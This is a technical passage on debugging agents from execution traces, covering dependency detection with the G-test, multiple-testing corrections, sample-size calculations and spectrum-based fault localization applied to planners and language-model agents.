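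The model can merge different actions or separate identical ones, which causes the same problems as event types that are too coarse or too fine. It can also miss a connection if an action and its result fall in different chunks. Errors like these usually make a link look weaker when they are unrelated to the outcome. In the invented example, "behind schedule" came next after 80% of forecast swaps and 20% of route changes. If the model mislabelled a fifth of each type of repair as the other, these figures would become 68% and 32%.

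Labelling errors related to the outcome are worse because they can create a false link between a label and failure. If the model is told that a run failed, it may label an ordinary search "misguided search", and that label will then appear only in failed runs. The developer should therefore hide the outcome from the model while it labels the actions. Including the resulting state in an event causes a milder form of the same problem. An event such as "search, wrong paper found" is already close to a failure, so linking it to failure shows where the run went wrong but not why the agent searched badly.

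Wang and colleagues caution that records with the same structure do not necessarily have the same meaning. For example, one system might record "done" when a tool has responded, while another might record it when the whole task is complete.

#### Checking the labels

To check the model's labels, people can label a random sample of the same log entries without seeing the model's answers or the outcome. The developer then compares the two sets of labels for each event type, and separately for failed and successful runs. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. If two people each choose "ordinary" for 90% of entries and "mistake" for the rest, entirely at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

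κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 91% of entries, κ = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Human labels are an imperfect standard too, because experts can disagree. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), agreement among four experts on one class of coordination problem was only 0.398, measured with a version of kappa for larger groups. Chen and colleagues used a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and found agreement of 0.72 on the component responsible for a failure and 0.64 on the step. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) cites a higher figure, a kappa of 0.88, for the expert labelling behind MAST, a set of 14 failure types. If people cannot agree on a class, the developer needs to redefine it before testing whether a model can recognise it.

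Models tend to be worst at labelling narrow classes of error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a test in which models labelled whole traces directly. They sometimes identified broad types of error, but had difficulty linking a failure to a particular turn or deciding whether a later response had repaired a mistake.

Some researchers save work by having several models label the data and checking only the cases where the models disagree. For *ReCast* (2026), three models looked for the step that caused each of 1,496 failures. All three agreed on 766 and two of the three agreed on 346, which left 384 for people to decide. Thierauf and Scheutz used two models, which fully agreed on 264 of 387 cases, and settled the other 123 by hand. But models can agree on a wrong answer, so people should also check a sample of the cases where the models agree.

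### Causes that nobody logged

If two runs fail for different reasons but leave identical records, any method that gives a single answer from the record must be wrong about at least one of them. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tests this situation with pairs of simulated runs. In each run, one of nine types of component chose the wrong item, such as the wrong document to update. The mistake had no visible effect until a later component updated that item and a final check found the error. The runs in each pair differed in which component had made the choice. Hiding the content of the choice made their records identical.

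Five language models identified the step where the mistake began in 34% to 97% of faulty runs when given the full record, but in none when the record omitted the content of the choice. In another test, the record contained only the fields that fitted OpenTelemetry, a widely used logging standard. The models still recognised almost every failed run, but found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. About 99% of their answers named the later step where the damage appeared, so the models largely agreed on the wrong step.

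The researchers also told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" when a record did not identify a single origin. Two of the five models still named an origin every time on the more detailed of the ambiguous records. A model's confident explanation is therefore not evidence that the log contains the cause.

Real logs have similar gaps. Chen and colleagues examined an earlier collection of 184 failures whose logs recorded the agents' outputs but not their inputs. In at least 21% of cases, a developer could not reliably identify the source of the failure. The records they made themselves also include the task, the system's design and settings, the full input to every step, and the details of each tool call where available. When they removed the inputs and the information about the system, one AI method's accuracy at finding the decisive step fell from 30% to 17%.

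An agent's reasoning is often missing as well. Wang and colleagues found that fewer logging systems record it than record inputs and results. Another model can only guess what the reasoning was. Repeating the task many times does not help if every log omits the same information. If Sentry's operators never recorded how long a sensor had been switched on, they could not work out from a thousand old reports whether depth or a timer had stopped it. They would have to record the time on new dives.

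## Finding statistical links between actions and later failures

Once each run is a sequence of named events, a program can search the traces for dependencies. This step, called dependency detection, checks whether a particular failure follows an event, or a short series of events, more or less often than it follows other events. Howe and Cohen illustrate it with the pair from the short trace mentioned earlier, the recovery action Substitute Projection and the failure Insufficient Progress.

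### Three kinds of pattern

Since failures and repairs alternate in a Phoenix trace, every failure except the first has two events just before it: the previous failure and its repair. The program tests each of these as a precursor, and also the two together. Howe writes the patterns with F for a failure and R for a recovery action. Suppose that a failure abbreviated as "ner" occurs, the planner repairs it with Substitute Projection, and Insufficient Progress comes next. This fragment counts towards three patterns:

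| Pattern | Precursor in this fragment | What the program ignores |
|---|---|---|
| [F F] | ner | Which repair came in between |
| [R F] | Substitute Projection | Which failure it repaired |
| [FR F] | ner, repaired by Substitute Projection | Nothing |

All three patterns may turn out to be significant, for different reasons. Insufficient Progress may tend to follow ner however the planner repairs it, Substitute Projection whatever failure that action repaired, or only the combination of the two. A later step, pruning, is meant to separate these possibilities.

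The program tests every pattern of the three kinds, so nobody has to suspect a particular repair beforehand. The early traces made this feasible. They contained at most eleven types of failure and eight recovery actions, according to Howe (1996), in *Local Search Dependency Detection*. That allows 11 × 11 = 121 patterns of the form [F F], 8 × 11 = 88 of the form [R F] and 11 × 8 × 11 = 968 of the form [FR F], or 1,177 in all. Each one takes a single pass through the traces. (With so many tests, some patterns will look significant by luck.)

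The procedure does not require the events to be failures and repairs. *Dependency Detection* mentions that the method had also been used to find sources of inefficiency in another planner's search, which is close to what the Remote Agent's analysts needed.

### The table of counts

For each pattern, the program fills in four counts: how often the precursor was followed by the failure, how often it was not, and the same two numbers for all other precursors. Howe (1996), in *Empirically Testing for Data Sensitivity*, gives the counts for the worked example:

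| | Followed by Insufficient Progress | Not followed by it | Total | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute Projection | 52 | 33 | 85 | 61% |
| Other recovery actions | 240 | 643 | 883 | 27% |
| All | 292 | 676 | 968 | 30% |

(The total of 968 matches the number of [FR F] patterns only by coincidence.)

Insufficient Progress is a common failure, so a developer could not tell from the first row alone whether 61% was unusual. Comparing it with the second row shows that the failure came after Substitute Projection more than twice as often as after the other repairs.

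### The G-test

To decide whether chance could explain such a gap, Howe and Cohen used the G-test. It compares each observed count, O, with the count to expect if there were no link, E:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over the cells of the table. If every observed count equals its expected count, G is zero, because ln 1 = 0. G grows as the observed counts move further from those expected by chance.

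In the standard version, called a test of independence, both rows should have the same failure rate if there is no link. The best estimate of that rate is the overall one, 292 out of 968. The expected count in a cell is therefore its row total times its column total, divided by 968. For Substitute Projection followed by Insufficient Progress, that is 85 × 292 / 968 = 25.64, about half the 52 observed. The full calculation is:

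| Cell | O | E | O ln(O/E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute Projection, followed | 52 | 25.64 | 36.77 |
| Substitute Projection, not followed | 33 | 59.36 | −19.37 |
| Other repairs, followed | 240 | 266.36 | −25.01 |
| Other repairs, not followed | 643 | 616.64 | 26.91 |

The last column adds up to 19.30, and doubling it gives G = 38.6. When there is no real link, G for a two-by-two table exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and 10.83 about 0.1% of the time (the usual p-values of .05 and .001). It reaches 38.6 or more about five times in ten billion.

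The value in *Detecting Dependencies* is higher, at 42.86. A slightly different calculation reproduces it exactly. This one treats the failure rate in the second row, 240 out of 883, as if it were known for certain, and tests only whether the first row fits it. Of 85 uses of Substitute Projection, 23.10 should then be followed by the failure and 61.90 should not:

G = 2 × [52 ln(52/23.10) + 33 ln(33/61.90)] = 2 × (42.19 − 20.76) = 42.86

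The same calculation also reproduces Howe's values of 40.42, when the 33 is changed to 35, and 4.319, for a table with about a tenth of the data.

Both 38.6 and 42.86 are highly significant, so the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion in this example. It can matter when a precursor is common, because the second row then has too few cases to treat its rate as known. In an invented example, a failure follows 29 of 50 uses of one repair and 21 of 50 uses of all the others. The independence test gives G = 2.57, which is not significant, while the other calculation gives 5.16, which is. The independence test is the right one for checking whether two rates differ.

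G depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the link. Howe (1996), in *G-Test Sensitivity to Execution Trace Size*, shows that G rises in proportion to the amount of data if the ratios stay the same. In the table with a tenth of the data, which has counts of 5, 3, 24 and 64, the failure follows 63% of the time against 27%. That gap is almost the same as before, but G is only just significant because there is less evidence. With enough traces, even trivial differences have a high G, so a developer needs the percentages to see how big a difference is.

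They also show its direction, which G does not, because G is high whether the failure follows a precursor unusually often or unusually rarely. If Insufficient Progress had followed only 5% of the uses of Substitute Projection, the repair might have been helping, although a different and worse failure could still have followed it.

### Pruning overlapping patterns

A single real link can produce many significant patterns. If Substitute Projection tends to lead to Insufficient Progress regardless of what it repaired, [R F] will be significant, and so may several [FR F] patterns that contain the same repair. Pruning removes the redundant patterns, which a developer might otherwise spend time studying separately.

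It relies on the additivity of G, which is why Howe chose the G-test over the more familiar chi-squared test. LibreTexts' *Repeated G–Tests of Goodness-of-Fit* illustrates this property with a study of how people fold their arms. Researchers counted how many people in six ethnic groups in Israel put the right arm on top, and compared each group with an even split. The six G values add up to 31.817. Pooling all six groups and comparing them with an even split gives a G of 25.067. The remaining 6.750 is exactly the value of a G-test for differences between the groups. The total G is therefore the sum of one part for the overall pattern and another for differences between the groups. Chi-squared values add up this way only approximately.

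In Phoenix, the pooled data are all 85 uses of Substitute Projection, and the groups divide them by the failure that was repaired. The G values for the groups add up to 45.89, against 42.86 for the pooled data. The difference of 3.035 is not significant, since it would have to exceed 3.84 even with only two groups, and the threshold rises with more groups. Knowing which failure came first therefore adds little, and the program can keep the general pattern, "Substitute Projection, then Insufficient Progress", and drop the more specific ones.

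The same counts of 52 and 33 could have given a different result if Insufficient Progress had followed 45 of the 50 uses of Substitute Projection after one type of failure, but only 7 of the 35 uses after all other types. Tested against the same background rate of 27%, the two groups would have G values of 87.9 and 1.0. Their sum would exceed the pooled value by 46.0, which is overwhelming evidence that the groups differ, so the program would keep the combination of failure and repair. The developer should then look at the planner's decision to use that repair for that failure, whereas the general pattern would have led them to look at the repair itself.

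The sums work only if every group is compared with the same fixed rate, which may be why Howe treats the second row that way in the published value. LibreTexts also warns against the usual small-sample corrections, because the corrected values no longer add up. It suggests exact tests when some counts are below about ten, but those aren't additive either. If the traces contain only a few examples of each combination, a real difference may not be statistically significant. The program can then merge two groups that behave differently, and the developer will see a moderate link for the repair as a whole instead of a strong link for one use of it.

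### Searching for longer patterns

The original method looks only at the two events just before a failure. Some harmful sequences may be longer, but the number of patterns multiplies with each added event. For longer precursors, Howe replaced the exhaustive search with a local search, which starts from a random pattern and improves it step by step. Howe (1996), in *Reducing the Search*, sets out the procedure:

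1. Choose a target failure, the number of events in the precursor, and the length of the window in which to look for them.
2. Fill the precursor with random events.
3. Take each position in turn, try every other event there, and keep whichever gives the highest G.
4. Repeat until no replacement raises G, then report the pattern and start again from a new random precursor.

The search moves towards higher values of G, so it can work only if a partly correct pattern already has a raised G. Howe (1996) notes in *Results* that the earlier Phoenix tests met this condition, since patterns that differed from a significant one in a single event were often significant too.

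The program can also count one occurrence of a precursor more than once, because successive windows overlap. It ends a window at each failure in turn, and records whether that failure is the target and whether the precursor's events appear before it in the right order. In a Phoenix trace, where every second event is a failure, three adjacent events can fall inside two successive seven-event windows and so contribute to the table twice. The G-test treats these as separate observations, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

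*Finding Dependencies in Phoenix Data* gives results for the 946-event traces mentioned earlier. For each of the eight target failures, the program ran 100 searches for three-event precursors. About a third found a significant dependency, and half of those were significant at the 1% level. The trial took three hours on a workstation of the time. With four-event precursors, an average of 18 searches in 200 reached the 1% level. Many of these searches started from sequences that, like their neighbours, never occurred in the traces, so the search had no better sequence to move to. More than half of the three-event precursors reappeared inside the four-event ones, so the longer searches partly found the same links again.

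The amount of work the local search saved depends on the length of the pattern. With 18 possible events per position, one pass over a three-event precursor tries 3 × 17 = 51 alternatives. If each of the 800 searches made at least one full pass, they tested at least 40,800 patterns, counting repeats. Testing every three-event precursor for all eight failures would have taken 46,656 tests. For four-event precursors, an exhaustive search would have needed about 840,000, so the local search saved substantial work.

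Howe also tried the search on artificial data, where the right answers were known. *Finding Dependencies in Synthetic Data* (Howe, 1996) reports the results for 27 sets of random events, each with three planted patterns. A planted precursor had a 5% chance of appearing at any position, and its target followed 80% of the time. With 15 or 25 event types and at least 500 events, the search found every pattern of length two and three. It found few patterns of any length with 35 event types, and no patterns of length four with either 15 or 35. In random data, a pattern that is nearly right is no better than one that is completely wrong, so the search has less to guide it than it had in Phoenix.

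This test measured how many real patterns the search missed. The more serious objection is that the search can report false ones, because keeping the highest G out of many tends to give a high G even when there are no real links. If the 51 tests in one pass were independent and there were no real links, there would be a 93% chance of at least one passing the 5% threshold and a 40% chance of at least one passing the 1% threshold. Tests on overlapping patterns are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why the "third of searches" in Phoenix shouldn't be compared with the 5% that a single test would produce by chance.

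Howe (1996) accepts the objection in *Conclusions*, writing that the .05 threshold "is no longer an accurate figure". Howe expected most of the dependencies to meet a stricter threshold because the searches were short and the best patterns had very low p-values. That is plausible for the best patterns but less so for those that only just reached the 1% level, which a developer would do better to treat as suggestions to test on new runs.

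Local search does help developers cope with the number of dependencies, which can easily overwhelm them. Several searches often end at the same pattern, and the program can then collect the significant patterns around it into a cluster. For the three-event precursors in Phoenix, between one and six of the sixteen alternatives at each position were also significant. Some of these were near-synonyms. For example, two of the failures were errors in calculating paths, and two of the recovery actions made a new plan but started from different points in the old one. A cluster containing both members of such a pair suggests that the developer could have given them a single name.

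All these searches use one sequence of events, although Phoenix's agents act at the same time. *Detecting Complex Dependencies in Categorical Data* (1995) extends dependency detection to several parallel streams, such as readings from different monitors in an intensive care unit.

### State-transition models

A list of short patterns may not show how they are connected. Suppose the invented fire-fighting planner has two dependencies: changing route after running low on fuel tends to put it behind schedule, and swapping forecasts when it is behind schedule tends to leave it low on fuel. Each looks like a minor, separate problem, but together they form a loop that the planner can repeat until the fire is out of control.

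A state-transition diagram makes such a loop visible. Each state is a node, and each step from one state to another is an arrow, usually labelled with how often that step occurs. Howe and Pyeatt, in *Constructing Transition Models of AI Planner Behavior*, built such diagrams from execution traces by combining dependency detection with CHAID, an older statistical method that sorts cases into groups with different outcomes. Their algorithm merges some states to keep the diagram readable. The diagrams captured the sequences and cycles in artificial examples, and showed some important features of how two AI planning and control systems behaved.

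Howe and Somlo (1997), in *Modeling Intelligent System Execution as State Transition Diagrams to Support Debugging*, present a later algorithm for the same purpose. They measured its accuracy on artificial data and used it to debug a neural network that drove a car in a racing simulator. Such a network has no named recovery actions, so the developer has to define events from what the car does, such as leaving the track or braking. The example shows that the approach isn't limited to planners like Phoenix. But the accuracy results were preliminary, and one debugging example can't establish that a diagram helps developers find faults faster than a list of dependencies would.

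Merging states also loses information, because a simple transition diagram shows only what tends to follow the current state, regardless of how the system got there. In the made-up split of the Substitute Projection data, Insufficient Progress followed 90% of the uses that came after one type of failure and 20% of those that came after other types. A diagram with a single node for Substitute Projection would have one arrow to Insufficient Progress, marked 61%, which describes neither case. To show the difference, the algorithm has to give that repair two nodes, but a diagram with a separate node for every possible history would be as hard to read as the traces.

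### A dependency and a single failure

Suppose a developer wants to know whether Substitute Projection caused the Insufficient Progress failure that came straight after it in one run. The failure followed 52 of the 85 uses of this repair. At the background rate of 27%, it would have followed about 23, so there were about 29 more than expected. Even if the repair caused all of the extra failures and never prevented any, it would be responsible for only 29 of the 52, or 56%, and the developer couldn't tell from the counts which ones. The developer has to look at the run itself, for instance by checking whether the substituted forecast was wrong.

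The dependency does not help explain most cases of Insufficient Progress. Of the 292 in the table, 240 (82%) followed a recovery action other than Substitute Projection, so a developer who fixed Substitute Projection perfectly would still have to explain those cases.

Howe suggests that a recurring pattern may be an early warning of a failure or a partial cause of it. The planner could use the pattern as a warning immediately, by checking a bulldozer's progress sooner after each use of the Substitute Projection repair. This would make sense even if the repair were harmless and the planner merely tended to choose it when a fire was spreading fast. Removing the repair would make sense only if it contributed to the failures, which is impossible to tell from the counts alone.

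## How many runs are needed and how false alarms arise

*Sensitivity of Dependency Detection to the Size of Execution Traces* (Howe, 1996) notes that collecting execution traces often takes a lot of resources, so developers want to know the fewest runs they need. The number depends mostly on how strong a link they hope to find. The statistic G, which measures the evidence for a link, grows in proportion to the data if the percentages stay the same, so each use of a repair adds roughly the same amount to G. The 85 uses of Substitute Projection gave a G of 42.86, or about 0.50 each. At that rate, eight uses are enough to pass the 5% threshold of 3.84.

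Detecting weaker links takes far more data. If a failure followed some other repair 32% of the time and the rest 27% of the time, each use would add only 0.012 to G, so reaching the threshold would take 314 uses. Howe concludes that a few traces are enough for a developer who wants to find any dependencies at all, but that finding rare or obscure ones takes many more.

These figures assume that the percentages come out exactly as expected. In practice they vary, so a real link that is expected to just reach the threshold has roughly an even chance of falling short. A test's power is the probability that it will detect a real link of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

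### A calculation for a rare failure

Suppose that in the invented fire-fighting planner, a certain failure follows 6% of forecast swaps but only 2% of other repairs, and that other repairs are ten times as common as swaps. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.06 × 0.94 + (0.02 × 0.98)/10] / (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 286

forecast swaps. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two percentages, and the divisor is the square of the difference between them. If the planner swaps forecasts once in every four runs, 286 swaps take about 1,144 runs. The failure should follow about 17 of those swaps, compared with about 6 if swaps were no worse than other repairs.

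Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. For example, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports tests of language-model agents that fix software. Each agent made ten passes over the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 runs in all, and its success rate typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points between passes. With that much variation, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

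For rare failures, the number of failures matters more than the number of runs. In *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation* (2005), Liblit, Naik and colleagues searched for links between crashes or wrong output in ordinary programs and simple conditions in the code, such as a variable being negative. They could identify a condition that pointed to a bug once they had 10 to 40 failed runs in which it was true. In an image-processing program called EXIF, one bug required 12 such failures, which took 300 runs to collect, and another required 13, which took 21,000 runs. If a kind of failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, a developer who needs F examples of it must therefore collect about F/p runs.

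With fewer failures, the estimates become very imprecise. The relative error of an estimated failure rate is about 1/√F, where F is the number of failures, so it is 58% with three failures and 10% with a hundred. Küçük, Henderson and Podgurski (2019), in *The Impact of Rare Failures on Statistical Fault Localization*, studied 395 faulty versions of six Java programs, whose test suites contained on average only two to four failing tests. Statistical rankings of suspicious code performed poorly with so few failures. When the researchers merged some of the suites, the ranking was at least as good as before in 35 of 40 cases. That is only weak evidence that more tests help, since the 35 include cases where the ranking stayed the same.

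### How stable the Phoenix results were

Howe and Cohen checked whether slightly more or fewer traces would have changed what they found in Phoenix. For every dependency from four sets of traces, they slightly changed the two counts in the first row of its table, one at a time, and repeated the G-test. These counts show how often the failure did and did not follow the precursor. According to *Empirically Testing for Data Sensitivity*, about 65% of the dependencies stayed significant. Of the 44 that did not, 23 had a first-row count below five.

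This test measures how fragile a result is, not whether the link is real. A false alarm based on large counts would survive it, while a real link to a rare failure might not. Howe therefore advises scepticism about rare patterns, but warns that a developer who discards every fragile dependency may miss rare events. Collecting more traces is the way to find out which fragile dependencies are real.

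As Liblit and colleagues reduced the number of runs of the programs they studied, the links to rare bugs were also the first to disappear.

### False alarms from testing many patterns

A planner with ten types of failure and eight recovery actions has 100 [F F], 80 [R F] and 800 [FR F] patterns, or 980 in total. Testing each pattern at the 5% level will produce about 49 false alarms if no real links exist.

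The same check applies to the Phoenix results. If 44 dependencies were about 35% of the total, the four sets contained roughly 126, or 31 per set. Phoenix had up to 1,177 patterns, so a 5% false-alarm rate would produce up to 59 false alarms. This comparison is rough, because many patterns were too rare to produce a false alarm and pruning may have removed others. Still, the number of dependencies is no evidence that any of them were real. The strength of individual links is better evidence. In the test of independence, Substitute Projection had a G of 38.6. Chance alone would produce a value that high about five times in ten billion tests, so running 1,177 tests cannot explain it.

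#### Two corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 980 tests, a pattern needs a p-value below 0.05/980 = 0.000051, which corresponds to a G above 16.4. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less, but it also misses real links. Substitute Projection would pass easily, but it would fail with the same percentages in a tenth of the data, where G is 4.3. In the rare-failure example, the developer would need about 3,500 runs instead of 1,144.

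The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported links. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with k × 0.05/980. It then finds the last p-value below its limit and reports the pattern with that p-value and all those before it. The limit for the 30th p-value, for example, is 0.0015, which is 30 times looser than Bonferroni's.

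In an invented search, 40 of the 980 patterns are real links, each with a typical G of about 12. On average, the three approaches would give these results:

| Correction | Highest p-value accepted | Real links found | Real links missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 38 | 2 | 47 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | About 0.0013 | 25 | 15 | 1 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000051 | 12 | 28 | Almost none |

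Hämäläinen and Webb (2017), in *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery*, say that researchers often prefer to control the false discovery rate in exploratory work, and that stricter control suits cases where a false discovery is intolerable. Recent work on language-model agents uses both. *AgentAssay* (2026) tests suites of agent tasks, and a single false alarm can fail a whole suite. It uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which relaxes the limit slightly after each significant result. With 980 patterns and a dozen links, this makes almost no difference. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of agents that review code, uses Benjamini-Hochberg to control the false discovery rate at 5%.

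The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways. Phoenix's patterns can break this condition, because if one failure follows a repair more often, other failures must follow it less often. A stricter version of the procedure allows for such relationships, but with 980 tests it divides the p-value thresholds by about 7.5.

#### Testing candidates on separate runs

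A developer can also reduce the number of tests that need correcting. Hämäläinen and Webb describe hold-out evaluation, which uses some of the data to search for patterns and the rest to test them. If the search produces ten candidates, the Bonferroni limit for the second stage is 0.005 instead of 0.000051. But each stage has less data, so a rare pattern may appear in only one part of the data.

Hold-out evaluation is especially useful after a local search, which keeps the best of many patterns. Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, trace three common faults of learning programs to choosing the highest score without adjusting for the number of scores compared. A pattern's score on the held-out runs isn't biased by this selection, because those runs weren't used to choose the pattern.

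### Events in the same run are not independent

The G-test treats every use of a repair as separate evidence. But a single run with a fast-moving fire may contain ten forecast swaps and ten delays, all due to the same wind. Counting them as ten observations makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Small accidents can have the same effect. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which the same agent, with the same settings, began a programming task with identical reasoning. The wording then diverged slightly between the runs, and the agent searched one file in the first and a whole directory in the second. Only the second run succeeded. The agent's later actions in each run depended partly on this early difference.

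The design effect measures how much information is lost when observations in the same group are correlated. If each group contains R observations and the correlation between them is ρ, the design effect is 1 + (R − 1)ρ. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 language models 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On average, all five of a model's runs had the same result on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation was 0.744, which gives a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.744 = 3.98. For predicting performance on new problems, a model's 495 runs with one prompt were therefore worth about 124 independent runs.

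In a planner, the groups are runs and the observations are the events within them. If each run contained five uses of a repair, with a correlation of 0.25 between them, the design effect would be 2, and a rough correction would halve G. Substitute Projection's G of 38.6 would fall to 19.3, still above the Bonferroni limit, but a link with a G of 6 would no longer be significant even at the 5% level.

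A more reliable remedy is to resample whole runs. The program draws runs at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It recalculates the difference between the two failure percentages, and repeats this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results shows how much the difference could vary by chance. If that range includes zero, the link may not be real. Where developers ran each task several times, the program should resample whole tasks, as Zhou and colleagues recommend for their programming problems.

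Shuffling works well if the question is whether an action makes the whole run more likely to fail. The program keeps each run's events unchanged and shuffles the labels "failed" and "succeeded" among the runs, which breaks any link between actions and outcomes. It then tests every pattern and records the highest G. After a thousand shuffles, the threshold for the real data is the value that only 5% of these highest scores exceed. This also corrects for multiple testing, and Hämäläinen and Webb note that such methods adapt to any relationships between the tests. If the developer used a local search, the program has to repeat the entire search after each shuffle, which can take a long time.

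### Small counts

The thresholds for G come from an approximation that works well only when the counts are reasonably large. In *A new correlation coefficient between categorical, ordinal and interval variables*, Baak, Koopman and colleagues (2018) warn that the standard approximation gives incorrect p-values for sparse data. In an extreme case, a precursor occurs only once and is followed by a failure that usually follows 10% of events. G is then about 4.6, which passes the 5% threshold, although this would happen by chance 10% of the time.

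Phoenix's longer patterns were prone to this problem. The table for Substitute Projection covers 968 repairs, and there were up to 968 patterns combining a failure, its repair and the next failure, so an average pattern would have occurred about once.

Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible arrangements of the data. Hämäläinen and Webb give an example with 20 observations, of which ten include the precursor and four include the failure. The link is strongest when all four failures occur in observations that include the precursor. This happens in 210 of the 4,845 ways to place the four failures, so its probability by chance is 210/4,845 = 0.043. The G-test also counts links in the opposite direction, so the comparable exact figure is twice as large, 0.087. For the same table, G is 6.56 and its approximate p-value is 0.010, which overstates the evidence because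 the exact figure is almost nine times as large.

The exact test also shows which patterns are too rare to be worth testing. If the developer tests two patterns with the Bonferroni correction, each needs a p-value below 0.025, which the pattern in this example cannot reach. The developer can leave that pattern out and divide the 5% by a smaller number, provided the decision depends only on the totals and not on whether the failures followed the precursor. Exact tests assume independent observations, so they do not replace resampling when many events come from one run.

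### Deciding which links to investigate

A 5% threshold does not depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a link has probability q of being real, investigating it takes effort C, and missing a real link causes a loss V, measured in the same units as C. Investigating is worthwhile if q × V is greater than C, or equivalently if q is greater than C/V.

The developer can estimate q from the number of links found. In the invented search, the uncorrected tests report about 85 links. At most about 49 of these should be false alarms, so at least 36 are probably real. The strongest 26, which Benjamini-Hochberg would report, are nearly all real and deserve attention first. The other 59 include about 13 real links, so q is about 22% for this group. They are worth investigating if missing a real link would be worse than losing the time needed for about 4.5 searches, which is a little over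 two days of work if each search takes half a day. A fault that could destroy a spacecraft easily justifies the effort, but one that delays a simulated bulldozer by a minute probably doesn't. The developer should also lower q to allow for real links that may turn out to have harmless explanations, since finding those saves nothing.

When new runs take less effort than an investigation, the developer can test the doubtful links on new runs first. *ProbeAgent* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents by creating new tasks to see whether the same agent repeats an error. Within the group of 59, q is higher for the links with the smallest p-values, so the developer should start with those and stop when q falls below C/V.

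## Ranking suspect actions in failed runs of language-model agents

Dependency detection finds links that hold across many runs, but a developer of a language-model agent often starts with a single failed run and has to decide which of, say, fifty logged actions to look at first. Spectrum-based fault localization, a method from software debugging, ranks the actions so that the developer can start with the most suspicious. It gives an action a higher suspiciousness score the more the action appears in failed runs and the less it appears in successful ones.

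In ordinary software, the suspects are pieces of code. *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short program that calculates a fee, in which one line multiplies by 0.20 instead of 0.10. Two of five tests fail. The faulty line runs in both failing tests and no passing test, so it gets the highest possible score, 1. The condition just above it runs in both failing tests and one passing test, so it scores 0.75. Lines that run in every test score 0.5.

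### Three formulas and where they disagree

Suppose there are F failed runs and S successful ones, and that an action appears in f of the failed runs and s of the successful ones. Three common formulas are:

Tarantula = (f/F) / (f/F + s/S)

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + s))

Kulczynski2 = ½ × [f/F + f/(f + s)]

Ochiai and Kulczynski2 both combine the share of failed runs that contain the action, f/F, with the failure rate among runs that contain it, f/(f + s). Kulczynski2 is the average of the two, and Ochiai is the square root of their product. Tarantula compares how common the action is in failed runs with how common it is in successful ones.

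Take an agent with 12 failed runs and 8 successful ones:

| Action | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | Tarantula | Ochiai | Kulczynski2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Tarantula ranks B first. No successful run contains B, so s is zero and the formula gives 1, whether B appears in two failed runs or in all twelve. Two failed runs are very little evidence against B, because two runs picked at random from these twenty would both be failures 35% of the time. For A, the chance of at least nine failures among ten runs picked at random is about 1%.

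Ochiai and Kulczynski2 rightly rank A first, but they place C close behind it. Every run contains C, so its presence cannot distinguish failures from successes, and Tarantula gives it a neutral 0.50. C's Ochiai score is the square root of the overall failure rate, √(12/20). If 18 of the 20 runs had failed, C would have scored 0.95. A developer who uses Ochiai should therefore compare each action's score with the score of an action that appears in every run.

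Unlike G, all three scores stay the same if every count is multiplied by ten, so they rank suspects without showing whether the top one is there by chance. Checking that requires a significance test, corrected for the number of actions on the list.

#### Too little contrast

If all 20 runs fail, Tarantula's formula divides by zero. The other two formulas still produce numbers, but they rank actions only by how common they are, so "load map" comes top. *SemLoc* (2026) states the underlying assumption that a failing run executes the program differently from the passing ones. This assumption can fail even when some runs succeed. If an agent performs the same search in every run but sometimes misreads the results, a log that records only "search" will show no difference between the failing and passing runs.

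Successful runs can also make a faulty action seem harmless. Agents often notice and repair their own mistakes, so *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that a successful run may contain the same action that causes failures in other runs.

### Scores for learned policies

Before anyone used these scores on language-model agents, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) applied them to policies trained to play games, in *Ranking Policy Decisions*. They varied the runs by replacing the policy's action in randomly chosen states with a default, usually a repeat of the previous action. They labelled a run as passing if its reward exceeded a threshold, which they set so that passing and failing runs were roughly balanced. They then used four formulas, including Tarantula and Ochiai, to rank the states by how much the policy's own choice there seemed to matter.

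To check the rankings, the researchers let the policy choose only in the top-ranked states and used the default everywhere else. In CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the policy had to choose in 31% of the states to recover 90% of its performance, compared with 65% of the states under a random ranking. In the video game Pong, the figures were 21% and 79%. In six other games, the policy never recovered 90% of its performance because the test runs had visited too few of the possible states. The ranking also identifies important decisions that can be correct, such as braking at the edge of a cliff.

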